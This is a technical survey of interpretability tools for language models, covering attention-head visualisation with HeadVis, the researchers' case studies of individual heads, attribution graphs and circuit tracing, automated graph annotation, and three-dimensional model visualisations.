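Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head, because earlier work suggested that such tokens help models carry context forward. Attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24 per cent at a distance of five tokens, but the change had no effect on GPT-2 or a small Llama model, had mixed effects on a third model, and may have harmed a larger Llama.

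The researchers conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's behaviour without controlling it. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because it pushed every head in the same direction, which could help some heads and disrupt others. They did not confirm that attention also rose at the longer distances where they looked for effects, and they ran each Llama test with only two random seeds.

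In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the dispute and reject both extremes. They regard attention pictures as a source of hypotheses, which researchers should test by removing or altering heads. They cite work in which removing some heads with high average attention made little difference, while less prominent heads proved essential. Removing a head can still give misleading results if other heads compensate for it.

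Applied work still uses attention as a partial explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) highlights the sentences in a court case that get the most attention when a model predicts which laws apply, then checks how the predictions change without them. Removing the sentences is a better test than inspecting the highlights, but it shows only that the sentences matter. Researchers would have to change a particular head's attention to those sentences, while leaving the text alone, to show that this attention matters.

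## One attention head across a whole dataset: HeadVis

BertViz shows one text at a time and AttentionViz shows a few hundred sentences, but a head may behave quite differently on the rest of what a model reads. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) named heads after their roles on single prompts, but warned that they did not expect those heads to play only those roles elsewhere. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (May 2026) introduced an interactive tool for finding out what else a head does. They used it on four heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it worked much better on some than on others.

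### Why a head is harder to picture than a neuron

An MLP neuron produces one number per token, so researchers can describe it by collecting the passages where that number is highest. The neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by that number. An attention head produces a weight for every pair of tokens, and what it adds depends on the tokens it attends to.

A head can also look for many things at once. Leaving position aside, its attention score before softmax, for a query token in state $x_q$ and a key token in state $x_k$, is

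$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma_i\,(u_i \cdot x_q)(v_i \cdot x_k)$$

Each term multiplies the query token's position along one direction by the key token's position along another, then scales the product by $\sigma_i$. The number of terms, $d$, is the length of the head's query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. If $d$ were 1, the head would respond to a single pairing, such as pronouns with names, and two lists of tokens would describe it fairly well. Luger and colleagues doubt that sums of such one-term heads can approximate every real head.

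### From a map of heads to coloured text

HeadVis opens with a scatterplot that has one dot per head. The user chooses what the axes and colours show, such as each head's layer or one of several metrics, and starts with the heads at the extremes.

One of these metrics is the induction score. An induction head continues repeated text. If token A was followed by token B earlier, the head attends from the next A back to that B, which helps the model predict B again. The induction score is the head's average attention weight over all pairs of tokens that fit this pattern in ordinary text. In "the cat saw the cat", the head should attend from the second "the" to the first "cat", and from the second "cat" to "saw". Weights of 0.9 and 0.7 would give a score of 0.8.

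The code release, Anthropic's *headvis*, also includes a previous-token score and entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention. All the metrics are simple calculations on attention weights or scores, so they can rank thousands of heads that nobody has looked at. But the induction score counts only exact repeats. Similarly, a researcher commenting on the post *some common confusion about induction heads* reported that some GPT-2 heads depended strongly on distant context but scored low on the usual induction test.

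Selecting a head opens the main view, which shows passages from the dataset with every token coloured by the largest weight it gives to any other token. Hovering over a token shows where it attends, and a key press switches the colours to the largest weight each token receives. The passages come from ten bands, ranging from the head's weakest attention to its strongest. The colouring skips the first token of each passage because it would otherwise dominate the colouring for many heads.

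In another view, HeadVis takes the pairs of tokens for which the head's output is largest and uses PCA to plot their queries, keys and outputs separately. Each output is the vector that the head copies from the key token, multiplied by the attention weight. Unlike AttentionViz's maps, the plot of outputs can show whether a head that attends in two situations writes different information in each.

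### Splitting a score into pairs of features

The remaining view, attributions, uses a method that Kamath and colleagues had developed. It replaces each token's state with a sum of features from a sparse dictionary, which turns the attention score into a sum over pairs of features:

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k \approx \sum_i \sum_j a_i\,b_j\,\left(f_i^\top W_{QK}\,g_j\right)$$

Here $a_i$ is the strength of feature $f_i$ at the query token, $b_j$ is the strength of feature $g_j$ at the key token, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Extra terms for a constant and for the dictionary's reconstruction error make the sum exact.

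In an invented example, the query token is "776" and the key token is "1". The query has a "776" feature of strength 2 and a "date" feature of strength 1. The key has a "1" feature of strength 3 and a "start of a number" feature of strength 1.

| Query feature | Key feature | Match through $W_{QK}$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "776" | "1" | 0.8 | 2 × 3 × 0.8 = 4.8 |
| "date" | "1" | 0.3 | 1 × 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 |
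| "776" | "start of a number" | 0.2 | 2 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.4 |
| "date" | "start of a number" | −0.1 | 1 × 1 × −0.1 = −0.1 |

The score is 6.0, and most of it comes from the pair in the top row. HeadVis lists such pairs for any link the user selects. It also lists pairs for the OV circuit, each matching a feature at the attended token with a feature it produces at the query token.

These lists explain a score but not the final attention weight, because softmax makes each token's weight depend on the other tokens' scores too. With only one other token, a score of 3 gets 95 per cent of the attention if the other token scores 0, and 12 per cent if it scores 5. Kamath and colleagues can also list the pairs for the other tokens, but someone has to inspect them by hand.

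Interventions suggest that the pairs matter. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the attributions pointed to a feature for names of aunts and uncles on the first "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues removed that feature from the key inputs of certain heads, but nowhere else, Haiku suggested generic aunts' names instead. They had to do this in roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads, probably because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions.

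### A head that matches rhymes

Luger and colleagues began with induction heads, which are the easiest case. Heads in early layers mostly copied exact repeats, while heads in middle layers matched more loosely. Some of these paired words with their translations or opposites, the first item of one list with the first item of another, or "aunt" with "uncle".

In a poem, one such head's largest attention weight was from "gleam", a word that had not appeared before. Both tokens of "gleam" attended to the line break after "dream". For the second token, the strongest feature pair was a query feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head matched the rhyme as an ordinary induction head matches a repeated word.

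The strongest OV pair linked "this token is a line break" to "say a line break", as in literal copying. So this head is unusual only in what determines where it attends. A line drawing would have shown the link from "gleam" to the line break, but readers would have had to notice the rhyme themselves.

### The line-width head

Another head came from Gurnee and colleagues' study of line breaks, where it helps to measure the width of each line. In HeadVis it turned out to attend in three unrelated situations:

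| Behaviour | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Line width | A line break | An earlier line break |
| Years from 1000 to 1999, which Haiku reads as two tokens | The last three digits, such as "776" | The "1" before them |
| Long words split into several tokens | A later part, such as "ability" | An earlier part, such as "interpret" |

These three account for most of the examples that Luger and colleagues saw. They form separate clusters in the PCA plots of queries, keys and outputs. The researchers coloured the dots by simple rules about tokens, without using the PCA. Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, meaning that it does several unrelated jobs.

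The researchers use PCA to generate hypotheses, not to test them, because behaviours can separate in the plot in ways that don't affect the attention score, or separate only in dimensions the plot leaves out. They add that a head could, in principle, have a structure that makes PCA as misleading as possible.

The clusters of keys are particularly weak evidence. The key token is always "1" for a year and a line break for line width, and in an early layer a token's state still depends heavily on which token it is. Many heads in that layer would therefore probably separate these keys whether or not they used the difference. Plotting the same tokens in a random head would show how much of the separation is specific to this head. For stronger evidence, Luger and colleagues suggest finding three new heads that each perform one of the jobs and together reproduce the original head's output. Nobody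 has yet done this for this head.

The year behaviour was also narrower than it looked: when the researchers tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only from 1000 to 1986. The attributions had paired "current token is 1" with a feature for the particular three digits, which fits every year from 1000 to 1999. Neither the coloured text nor the attributions had revealed the cut-off, and its cause is unknown. Both views explain links one at a time, so they can miss a rule about which links will occur.

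A polysemantic neuron always writes along the same direction, so later layers need other neurons to distinguish its meanings. A polysemantic head can write about years in one direction and line widths in another, so its output alone may be enough to distinguish its jobs. Luger and colleagues have not established whether this head's output is enough, or whether the head shares its jobs with other heads.

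### The answer-selection head

Kamath and colleagues had found a few heads that Haiku uses for multiple-choice questions. Asked when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, the model attends to the option that carries a "correct answer" feature and copies its letter. Weakening that feature on B and adding it to A or C changed which answer the model predicted.

Luger and colleagues looked at one of these heads in HeadVis, and none of its strongest examples was a multiple-choice question. The coloured text gave only a vague idea of what the head did, which they find typical of heads in the middle layers. PCA didn't help either, because the queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud.

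The attributions showed a clearer pattern. In a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification and a dialogue between two speakers, the key token had features marking it as relevant content, and the query token had features for being about to produce such content. The OV circuit then copied that content. But the features differed in each case, so the head could be doing one general job or many similar ones.

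The researchers multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that ended up nearby. The closest ones also marked relevant content in some way, although they were almost perpendicular to "correct answer" in the residual stream. This can happen because the key matrix discards most dimensions. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, 1) are perpendicular, but a matrix that keeps only the second coordinate turns both into 1. When the researchers repeated this with a year feature in the line-width head, all its closest neighbours were about years.

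With ten million features in the dictionary, some will be close to any chosen vector by chance. If the features were random vectors in 128 dimensions, the nearest would typically have a cosine of about 0.44 with the chosen vector. Random neighbours would not share a theme, so the evidence comes from the shared theme. But "relevant content" is a loose theme that could fit many features.

The researchers' best guess is that the head has one job, but they are not convinced. They examined only a handful of examples and could not describe the job precisely enough to check it against the rest of the dataset. With a clear description, a person or another model could search the examples for exceptions.

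### The item that does not belong

The fourth head attends mostly between places, with some people and sports teams, but the links in the coloured text made little sense. "Knicks" attended to "Kidd", while "Nets" did not, although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. Luger and colleagues therefore tested the head on their own sentences. "Madrid" attended to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid, and "Europe" attended to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

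They then generated 185 sentences, each stating that five cities are in one country when one of them is elsewhere. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended more strongly from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Picking a city at random would find the foreign one 20 per cent of the time.

The head does this through its query and key vectors. The researchers computed a query for each country from "The country X" and a key for each city from "The city X is well known", then subtracted the average query and the average key. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities are slightly similar, with a mean cosine of 0.17. After the head applies its query and key matrices, the mean cosine is −0.47 between a country and its own cities and 0.01 between a country and cities elsewhere.

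So the head lowers the scores of the other cities without needing to recognise the foreign one as odd, which is why Luger and colleagues call the behaviour same-set suppression. If four cities score −2 and the foreign one scores 0, softmax gives the foreign city 65 per cent of their combined attention and each of the others 9 per cent. In a picture of the attention weights, the foreign city stands out, but the suppression appears only as four faint links. The cosines don't explain why the head attends to places at all, because subtracting the averages removed whatever the cities had in common.

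### Why the words did not show the cause

In a passage about a trip to Zambia, one of the most puzzling links ran from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to "a", in "we've had a real laugh". The strongest pair of features for this link was Ivory Coast on the query side and Zambia on the key side. Ivory Coast was out of place in the passage.

Luger and colleagues replaced Ivory Coast with other places and measured the attention to "a":

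| Place in the text | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| The 51 other African countries | 0.27 (median) |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |

The low values for Zambia and its capital are consistent with suppression. But the median country's value is much closer to Zambia's than to Ivory Coast's, so something else must account for much of the 0.87.

The word "a" has nothing to do with Zambia, so the researchers looked for what had put the feature there. The only earlier token related to Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. HeadVis can rank all the model's heads by their attention between two chosen tokens, and the researchers used this to find an earlier head that attends from "a" to "chikumbuso" and writes the Zambian features at "a". The later head then uses these features to compute its key.

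A visualisation that shows only the words could not reveal this, however many examples it included, because by the middle layers the activation at "a" also carried information about Zambia. The swaps tested only the query side of this explanation. To test the key side, one could delete the earlier head's output at "a" and measure whether the later head still attends there.

Even so, same-set suppression is only part of what the head does. Some of its examples in the dataset don't involve places, and in others all the places come from the same region. The direction of attention also varies, since in the test sentences the country attended to the city that didn't fit, whereas here the attention came from the country that didn't fit. Luger and colleagues think both are cases of a broader behaviour that they have not managed to describe.

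### Units other than heads

The line-width head suggests that a single head can be too large a unit of analysis. A single head can also be too small a unit if several heads perform one function together. Luger and colleagues suspect that this happens, but they know of no confirmed example in a real language model that meets their criteria, one of which is that no single head can be understood on its own.

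In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided the weights of a small four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. They trained the pieces so that the model needs only a few of them for each text and still works when an adversarial search chooses the most damaging way to remove the others. In the attention layers, each piece typically spanned several heads. For example, one query piece responds to some verb forms, such as "is", and combines with a key piece to detect "it" followed by such a verb.

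*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the head as the unit of analysis but gives each head several descriptions. It takes the directions $u_i$ and $v_i$ from the formula for the score, along with similar directions from the OV circuit, and labels them with an automatic method designed for features. Researchers therefore don't have to guess a head's job and then look for examples. However, the directions in each set are perpendicular by construction, and the directions for a head's actual jobs need not be, so one job could be spread over several labels.

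Other methods learn a dictionary of features for the output of a whole attention layer, where each feature writes along one direction. They can separate the functions of a polysemantic head, but they split copying into many features because copying a different word requires a different output direction. Luger and colleagues would like to see these methods tried on heads that people already understand through HeadVis.

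### More than 36,000 heads on Neuronpedia

In June 2026, Neuronpedia added HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) introduces the pages with an induction head from Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a small model with 192 heads. In a passage that repeats the species name "Glenea anticepunctata", each token of the name attends to the token after its previous occurrence. Lin and Chanin found the head by sorting all 192 by induction score. Users can also sort heads by previous-token score, entropy and how much each token attends to itself.

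All the pages use text from the Pile, a large public collection, so a head's examples may not show behaviour that appears only in other kinds of text. Luger and colleagues particularly want more work on long transcripts, where heads may connect a reply to instructions given much earlier.

Anyone can browse precomputed metrics, coloured text and PCA plots. Computing attributions for new links requires a sparse dictionary for the model and a running server. Anthropic left the function that ranks heads for a chosen pair of tokens out of the public release. Tracing the link from "Ivory" to "a" back to "chikumbuso" used both attribution and head ranking.

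## Attribution graphs: drawing which features drive an answer

Luger and colleagues traced the link from "Ivory" back to a Zambian nonprofit by hand, one head at a time. An attribution graph automates this tracing across a whole model for a single prompt. Most of its nodes are features, and each line shows an estimate of how strongly one node raises or lowers another, so a reader can follow an answer back to words in the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues used such a graph to find the variables behind Haiku's line breaks.

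### A replacement model for one prompt

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the widely used method. It first replaces the model's MLPs, whose neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things, with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE rebuilds an activation from itself, but a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features can stand in for the MLP's calculation. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps rebuild the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

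Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the largest one took over from all the MLPs in the research model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50 per cent of test prompts. (The test left out easy prompts, on which the model was more than 80 per cent confident.)

To study one prompt, the researchers close this gap by adding back the transcoder's error at each layer and token, and by fixing the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the original model's values. The substitute's outputs then match the original's exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for that prompt, because the corrections are specific to it. Even on that prompt, the substitute may reach the same output in a different way.

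Fixing these values makes the direct effect of one feature on another a simple product:

$$A_{s \rightarrow t} = a_s\,w_{s \rightarrow t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of the source feature, and $w_{s \rightarrow t}$ is the total weight of all direct routes from the source's output to the target's input, through the residual stream and the attention heads. A source with strength 2 and weight 0.3 contributes 0.6 to the target. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input.

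The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the most likely next tokens and the transcoder's errors. Error nodes affect other nodes but have no inputs, so a path traced backwards ends when it reaches one. In one case, a user disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph could not show how the model had recognised the request.

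### Layout and pruning

The full graph has a column for each token and a row for each layer, with the prompt along the bottom and the candidate answers at the top. This layout makes the general direction of the calculation easy to see, but even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph according to each node's influence on the answer, which includes indirect routes. They drop the signs of the edges and scale each node's inputs to sum to one. If $A$ now stands for the table of scaled edges, the total influence along paths of every length is

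$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose the answer receives 3 from feature P and −1 from feature Q. P receives 2 from a prompt token and 2 from an error node, while Q receives 1 from the token. Scaling the absolute values to sum to 1 gives P 0.75 of the answer's input and Q 0.25, so Q counts towards influence even though it pushes against the answer. The token's influence is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625, and the error node's is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

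The researchers use two scores to measure how much of the calculation a graph captures. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes, which is 0.625 in this example. The completeness score gives partial credit by averaging the share of each node's immediate input that doesn't come from an error, with more weight on influential nodes. Here it is (1 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1) / 2 = 0.81.

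By default, pruning keeps the nodes that hold about 80 per cent of the influence, then the edges that hold about 98 per cent of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges 500-fold. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand, to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read. They show the effect on the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the research model completes with "SG":

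| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is a better guide than the threshold to how much of the answer the graph explains, and for this prompt the default graph has a completeness score of 0.70. A threshold of 0.80 doesn't mean that the graph explains 80 per cent of the answer, because each path counts once for every node on it. This is why the four influences in the example with P and Q sum to 2.

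### The "DAG" graph from full to grouped

Ameisen and colleagues' main worked example is a similar prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model completes with "DAG". Each token has roughly a hundred active features, so the full graph has many hundreds of nodes.

Even this full graph contains only active features, so it can't show that the model answered because something switched a feature off. For instance, Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. The researchers found this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", not by reading a single graph.

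Pruning removes the many weak contributions, but a typical pruned graph still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Many of the nodes do nearly the same thing. Three features on "Digital" respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but for this acronym only its first letter, D, matters. The researchers merge them into one box, called a supernode. Other prompts need this grouping too. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them.

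In the final graph, paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for saying each word's first letter in the right place. These lead to a box labelled "say DAG" and then to the answer. Other boxes represent that the text is in an acronym and that the N has already been written. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph leaves out.

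The weight of an arrow between two boxes is an average over the features in the target box. The researchers add up the input each feature gets from the source box, then average these totals, giving more weight to features that get a larger share of their input from outside their own box. If one feature gets 0.6 of its input from the source box and all of its input from outside its own box, and another gets 0.2 from the source box and half from outside its own, the arrow's weight is (1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) / 1.5 = 0.47, and the reader can't recover the two separate values from that number.

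Nobody has measured how much of the calculation this final drawing accounts for. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their grouped drawings because these leave out features that are necessary but dull, such as one for "this is a math problem" in a sum. The score for a pruned graph is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on how much the grouped drawing explains. A drawing with ten boxes can look like a complete explanation even if the pruned graph behind it scores only 0.70.

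### The interface and its release

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (29 May 2025) announced the public release of a code library and a website on Neuronpedia where anyone can generate, label and share graphs. People soon made more than 7,000 graphs there, according to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen's section of a review of the field by five organisations (introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath).

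*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), the library's paper, describes an interface with four panes. The first shows the pruned graph and has a control for pruning it further. When the user clicks a node, the second pane shows the nodes that affect it most and the nodes it affects most. The third shows the texts that activate the chosen feature most strongly and the output tokens it promotes, and the user can write a label there. In the fourth, the user collects important nodes and groups them into supernodes. The page's web address stores the finished drawing, so other people can open it and check which features each supernode contains.

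*Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, August 2025) announced that users could also steer nodes and supernodes from the graph. The demonstration uses the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma 2 2B completes with "Austin". The proposed path runs from Dallas to Texas, then to the capital of Texas. Suppressing the "capital" box changed the answer to "Texas". Suppressing the "Texas" box changed it to "Albany", the capital of New York, and adding a California feature produced "Sacramento". The model still named a state capital when "Texas" was suppressed, as expected from the graph if identifying the state and naming its capital are separate steps.

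Longer prompts are still hard to lay out. The same update added a button for prompts of more than 16 tokens that spreads the columns out and lets the user scroll sideways. The site accepted at most 64 tokens for Qwen3 4B, a newly added model, although the model was built to reason at length.

### Letting a language model group the features

Fully annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours, and most of the work is grouping features. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to do the annotation. The model first writes a short description of each feature, based on five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, and merges or removes weak groups. Annotating a small graph of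 40 to 80 features costs about five cents.

The instructions require the model to keep features that represent a concept separate from features that make the main model say it. This distinction matters for reading any such graph because a "Texas" feature and a "say Texas" feature play different parts in an answer, despite their similar labels.

Patel and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the unstated middle step and half with a country. It produced a group for the right state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the graph contained suitable features but the method failed to group them. In the third, the pruned graph had no such features. In steering tests, suppressing the groups lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling their strength raised it, which supports the grouping.

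The result is good, but the task was easy. GPT-5 mini was given the prompt and the main model's top three predictions, so it could have inferred the missing step, Texas, without the feature descriptions. It was instructed to take names from those descriptions and not from the prompt, and it did not invent a group in the one case where the features were absent, but one case is weak evidence. A better test would replace the Texas features with those for another state, without telling GPT-5 mini, and check whether the label changed.

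The researchers also compared their automatic groups with groups made by people on 15 graphs. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to it. It succeeded 67 per cent of the time for human groups and 81 per cent for automatic groups of the 50 top features, against 22 per cent for random groups. This test favours the automatic method, which forms its groups from those same descriptions. When the model had to pick out texts that activate a group's features, human and automatic groups both scored 82 per cent.

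The method ignores the edges and each feature's layer and token, so it groups features by meaning rather than by what they do in the graph. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the known steps. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) instead groups features by how they respond to a set of related prompts, which depends less on the wording of descriptions.

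Because grouping takes few resources, researchers can search many graphs for interesting ones. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, had a second model choose ten for review, and found two they considered interesting. In one, Gemma predicts "Fork" after a passage about a highway that "begins to follow the North". River features are active although the passage doesn't mention water, and Gemma's continuation then names a river. The researchers take this as a sign of planning, but "North Fork" is a common kind of river name, so the features could just be helping to choose the next word.

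### What fixed attention leaves out

An ordinary attribution graph shows what attention heads carry from one token to another, but not why they attend to the source token. For example, when Haiku completes "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show why the heads attended to that earlier "Sally".

Early attempts to fill this gap helped only a little. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues added features for the outputs of attention layers. These features showed which layer moved each piece of information, but researchers could often have guessed them from the old graph, and they did not explain the attention patterns.

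In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues combined their feature pairs, which explain a single head's attention scores, with a record of which heads carry each edge. This is hard to do in a transcoder graph because an edge can span many layers, and the number of possible routes through the heads grows exponentially with the distance. They therefore used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. For a source feature with strength $a_s$ and direction $v_s$, and a target feature with $a_t$ and $v_t$, head $h$ contributes

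$$a_s\,a_t\,\left(v_t^\top O_h V_h\,v_s\right)\,\text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

where $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the head's value and output matrices, and $p_s$ and $p_t$ are the positions of the two tokens. The price is that effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, so those edges may hold only for the exact prompt.

One of their examples shows how much can depend on the heads. Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Both answers trace back to rather general features on "banana", which don't explain the difference. But different heads carry the edges, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. When Kamath and colleagues replaced "yellow" with "red" only in the query inputs of these heads, Haiku's answer changed from yes to no. The same heads also seem to help it check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

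The extended graphs are still incomplete. In the multiple-choice question about the Second World War, error nodes hid how the model had identified the correct answer in the first place. The lists of feature pairs are also long. With 100 active features on each of two tokens, a single attention score splits into 10,000 pairs.

OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, instead makes attention part of the replacement model. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced each attention layer with thousands of simple heads. Only a few heads are active at a time, and each writes along one direction. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could draw graphs with these heads for Qwen3 1.7B. Triangles mark the attention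 nodes and circles mark the transcoder features. Selecting a triangle lists the query and key features that made it attend where it did.

Treating attention as fixed remains common elsewhere. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features in an image generator, does this and leaves the causes of attention to future work.

### Can researchers draw the story they expect?

Ameisen and colleagues concede that grouping features is "somewhat subjective". They group features by the texts that activate them, their effect on the output or their links, depending on the claim the drawing is meant to illustrate. In a graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the group for Jordan includes features for other celebrities and one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. With enough features to choose from, a researcher who expects a certain step can probably assemble a group for it.

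Labels can be wrong too. The researchers at first thought one feature was for any sum ending in 5, when it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They made this mistake even though they could test every addition feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Most concepts can't be tested this exhaustively.

They address such doubts by intervening on the model's features. In the acronym example, they reversed the sign of every feature in a box and measured the effect on the features in the other boxes. Suppressing the features for a word weakened those for its initial, as expected from the drawing. In the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the final 6 changed Haiku's answer from 95 to 98 but left the features for the sum's rough size mostly intact. This supports drawing separate paths for the last digit and the rough size.

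These tests are easier to pass than they look. The direct links are almost certain to pass, because the intervention uses the same weights and the same fixed attention patterns that produced the graph. Only the indirect effects, from one box through a second to a third, really test the graph. The researchers also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and adjusted the strength as needed. For example, reversing the "say _A" box barely changed the answer until they made the intervention five times as strong.

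A broader check avoids most of this selection. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues deleted every feature in turn and compared its effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good evidence that the graphs contain real information about which features influence which others. A separate test compared the effects of larger sets of changes in the original model and its substitute. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers, so short chains in a drawing are more trustworthy than long ones.

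The choice of transcoder also affects what the graph shows. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer has a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapses them into features in layer 1, which makes the graph easier to read but hides how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. Lindsey and colleagues write in their review that transcoders can also "shatter" geometric structure. For example, graphs for addition show a table of memorised digit pairs, while other researchers studying the same task found numbers arranged on a helix.

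The scores can't show which graph is right. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four kinds of transcoder, and the one with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score because it used more active features and so offered more paths. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore separates the replacement score from whether the substitute behaves like the original model. In a GPT-2 experiment in Lindsey and colleagues' review, extra training brought the substitute's predictions closer to the model's but lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705.

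None of these checks tests how the features were grouped into boxes. Suppressing a box shows that its features matter together, but a different grouping might pass the same test. Researchers could choose the groups and predict the effects before intervening, then compare the results with those for random groups of equal influence. Automatic grouping also makes it practical for several models or people to group the same graph independently. A step that appears in only one of their drawings would need stronger evidence.

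## Three-dimensional scenes and point clouds that can be navigated

In an attribution graph, a node's position shows its token and layer. Three-dimensional scenes of a model's architecture also use position to show where each component sits. In a point cloud, position comes from a projection of activations or features, so the axes have no meaning until someone interprets them. The two kinds of three-dimensional view can look alike, and users can often navigate both. But the designer chooses the gaps between blocks in an architecture scene, while people tend to read a gap in a point cloud as a finding about the model.

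### Scenes that draw the architecture

Brendan Bycroft's LLM Visualization is a web page that draws a GPT-style model as stacks of blocks, with one small cell for every number. Blue cells are weights and green cells are values the model is computing. Schedule Interpreter's *Large Language Model LLM visual and interactive* (2024), which recommends the page to artists and translators, explains that users can switch between several models and rotate, zoom and fly around the structure.

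The project's own description, copied on the directory site Ecosyste.ms, calls it a model "running inference", which means computing an output from an input. The small model in the guided tour does this. It has about 85,000 parameters and sorts six letters, turning CBABBC into ABBBCC. According to SourcePulse's *llm-viz by bbycroft*, it comes from a teaching example by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The larger models, such as GPT-2, appear at the right size but without their weights, so those scenes show only the shape of the network.

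In March 2026 another developer released LLM-Visualized, which draws GPT-2 Small. AInauten News' *Show HN* (2026) reports that it shows activations and attention scores from an actual run of the model, in both flat and three-dimensional views. GPT-2 Small has about 1,460 times as many parameters as Bycroft's letter sorter. Drawing one cell per parameter would put 15 cells in each pixel of a 4K monitor, so a scene of a model this size has to summarise most of it.

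*GPT-2's Attention Weights, Visualized* (Parhar) presents a simpler scene that shows only GPT-2 Small's attention weights. It puts the two tokens of each pair on the horizontal axes and stacks the 12 heads of a layer on the vertical axis. Users can drag and zoom, and hover over a point to see its exact weight and token pair. A 20-token prompt produces 4,800 points per layer, of which 2,280 are zero because tokens cannot attend to later ones. The vertical axis adds little because heads are numbered arbitrarily, so a pattern that runs from head 3 to head 4 means nothing. Twelve small heat maps would show the same weights without any being hidden behind others.

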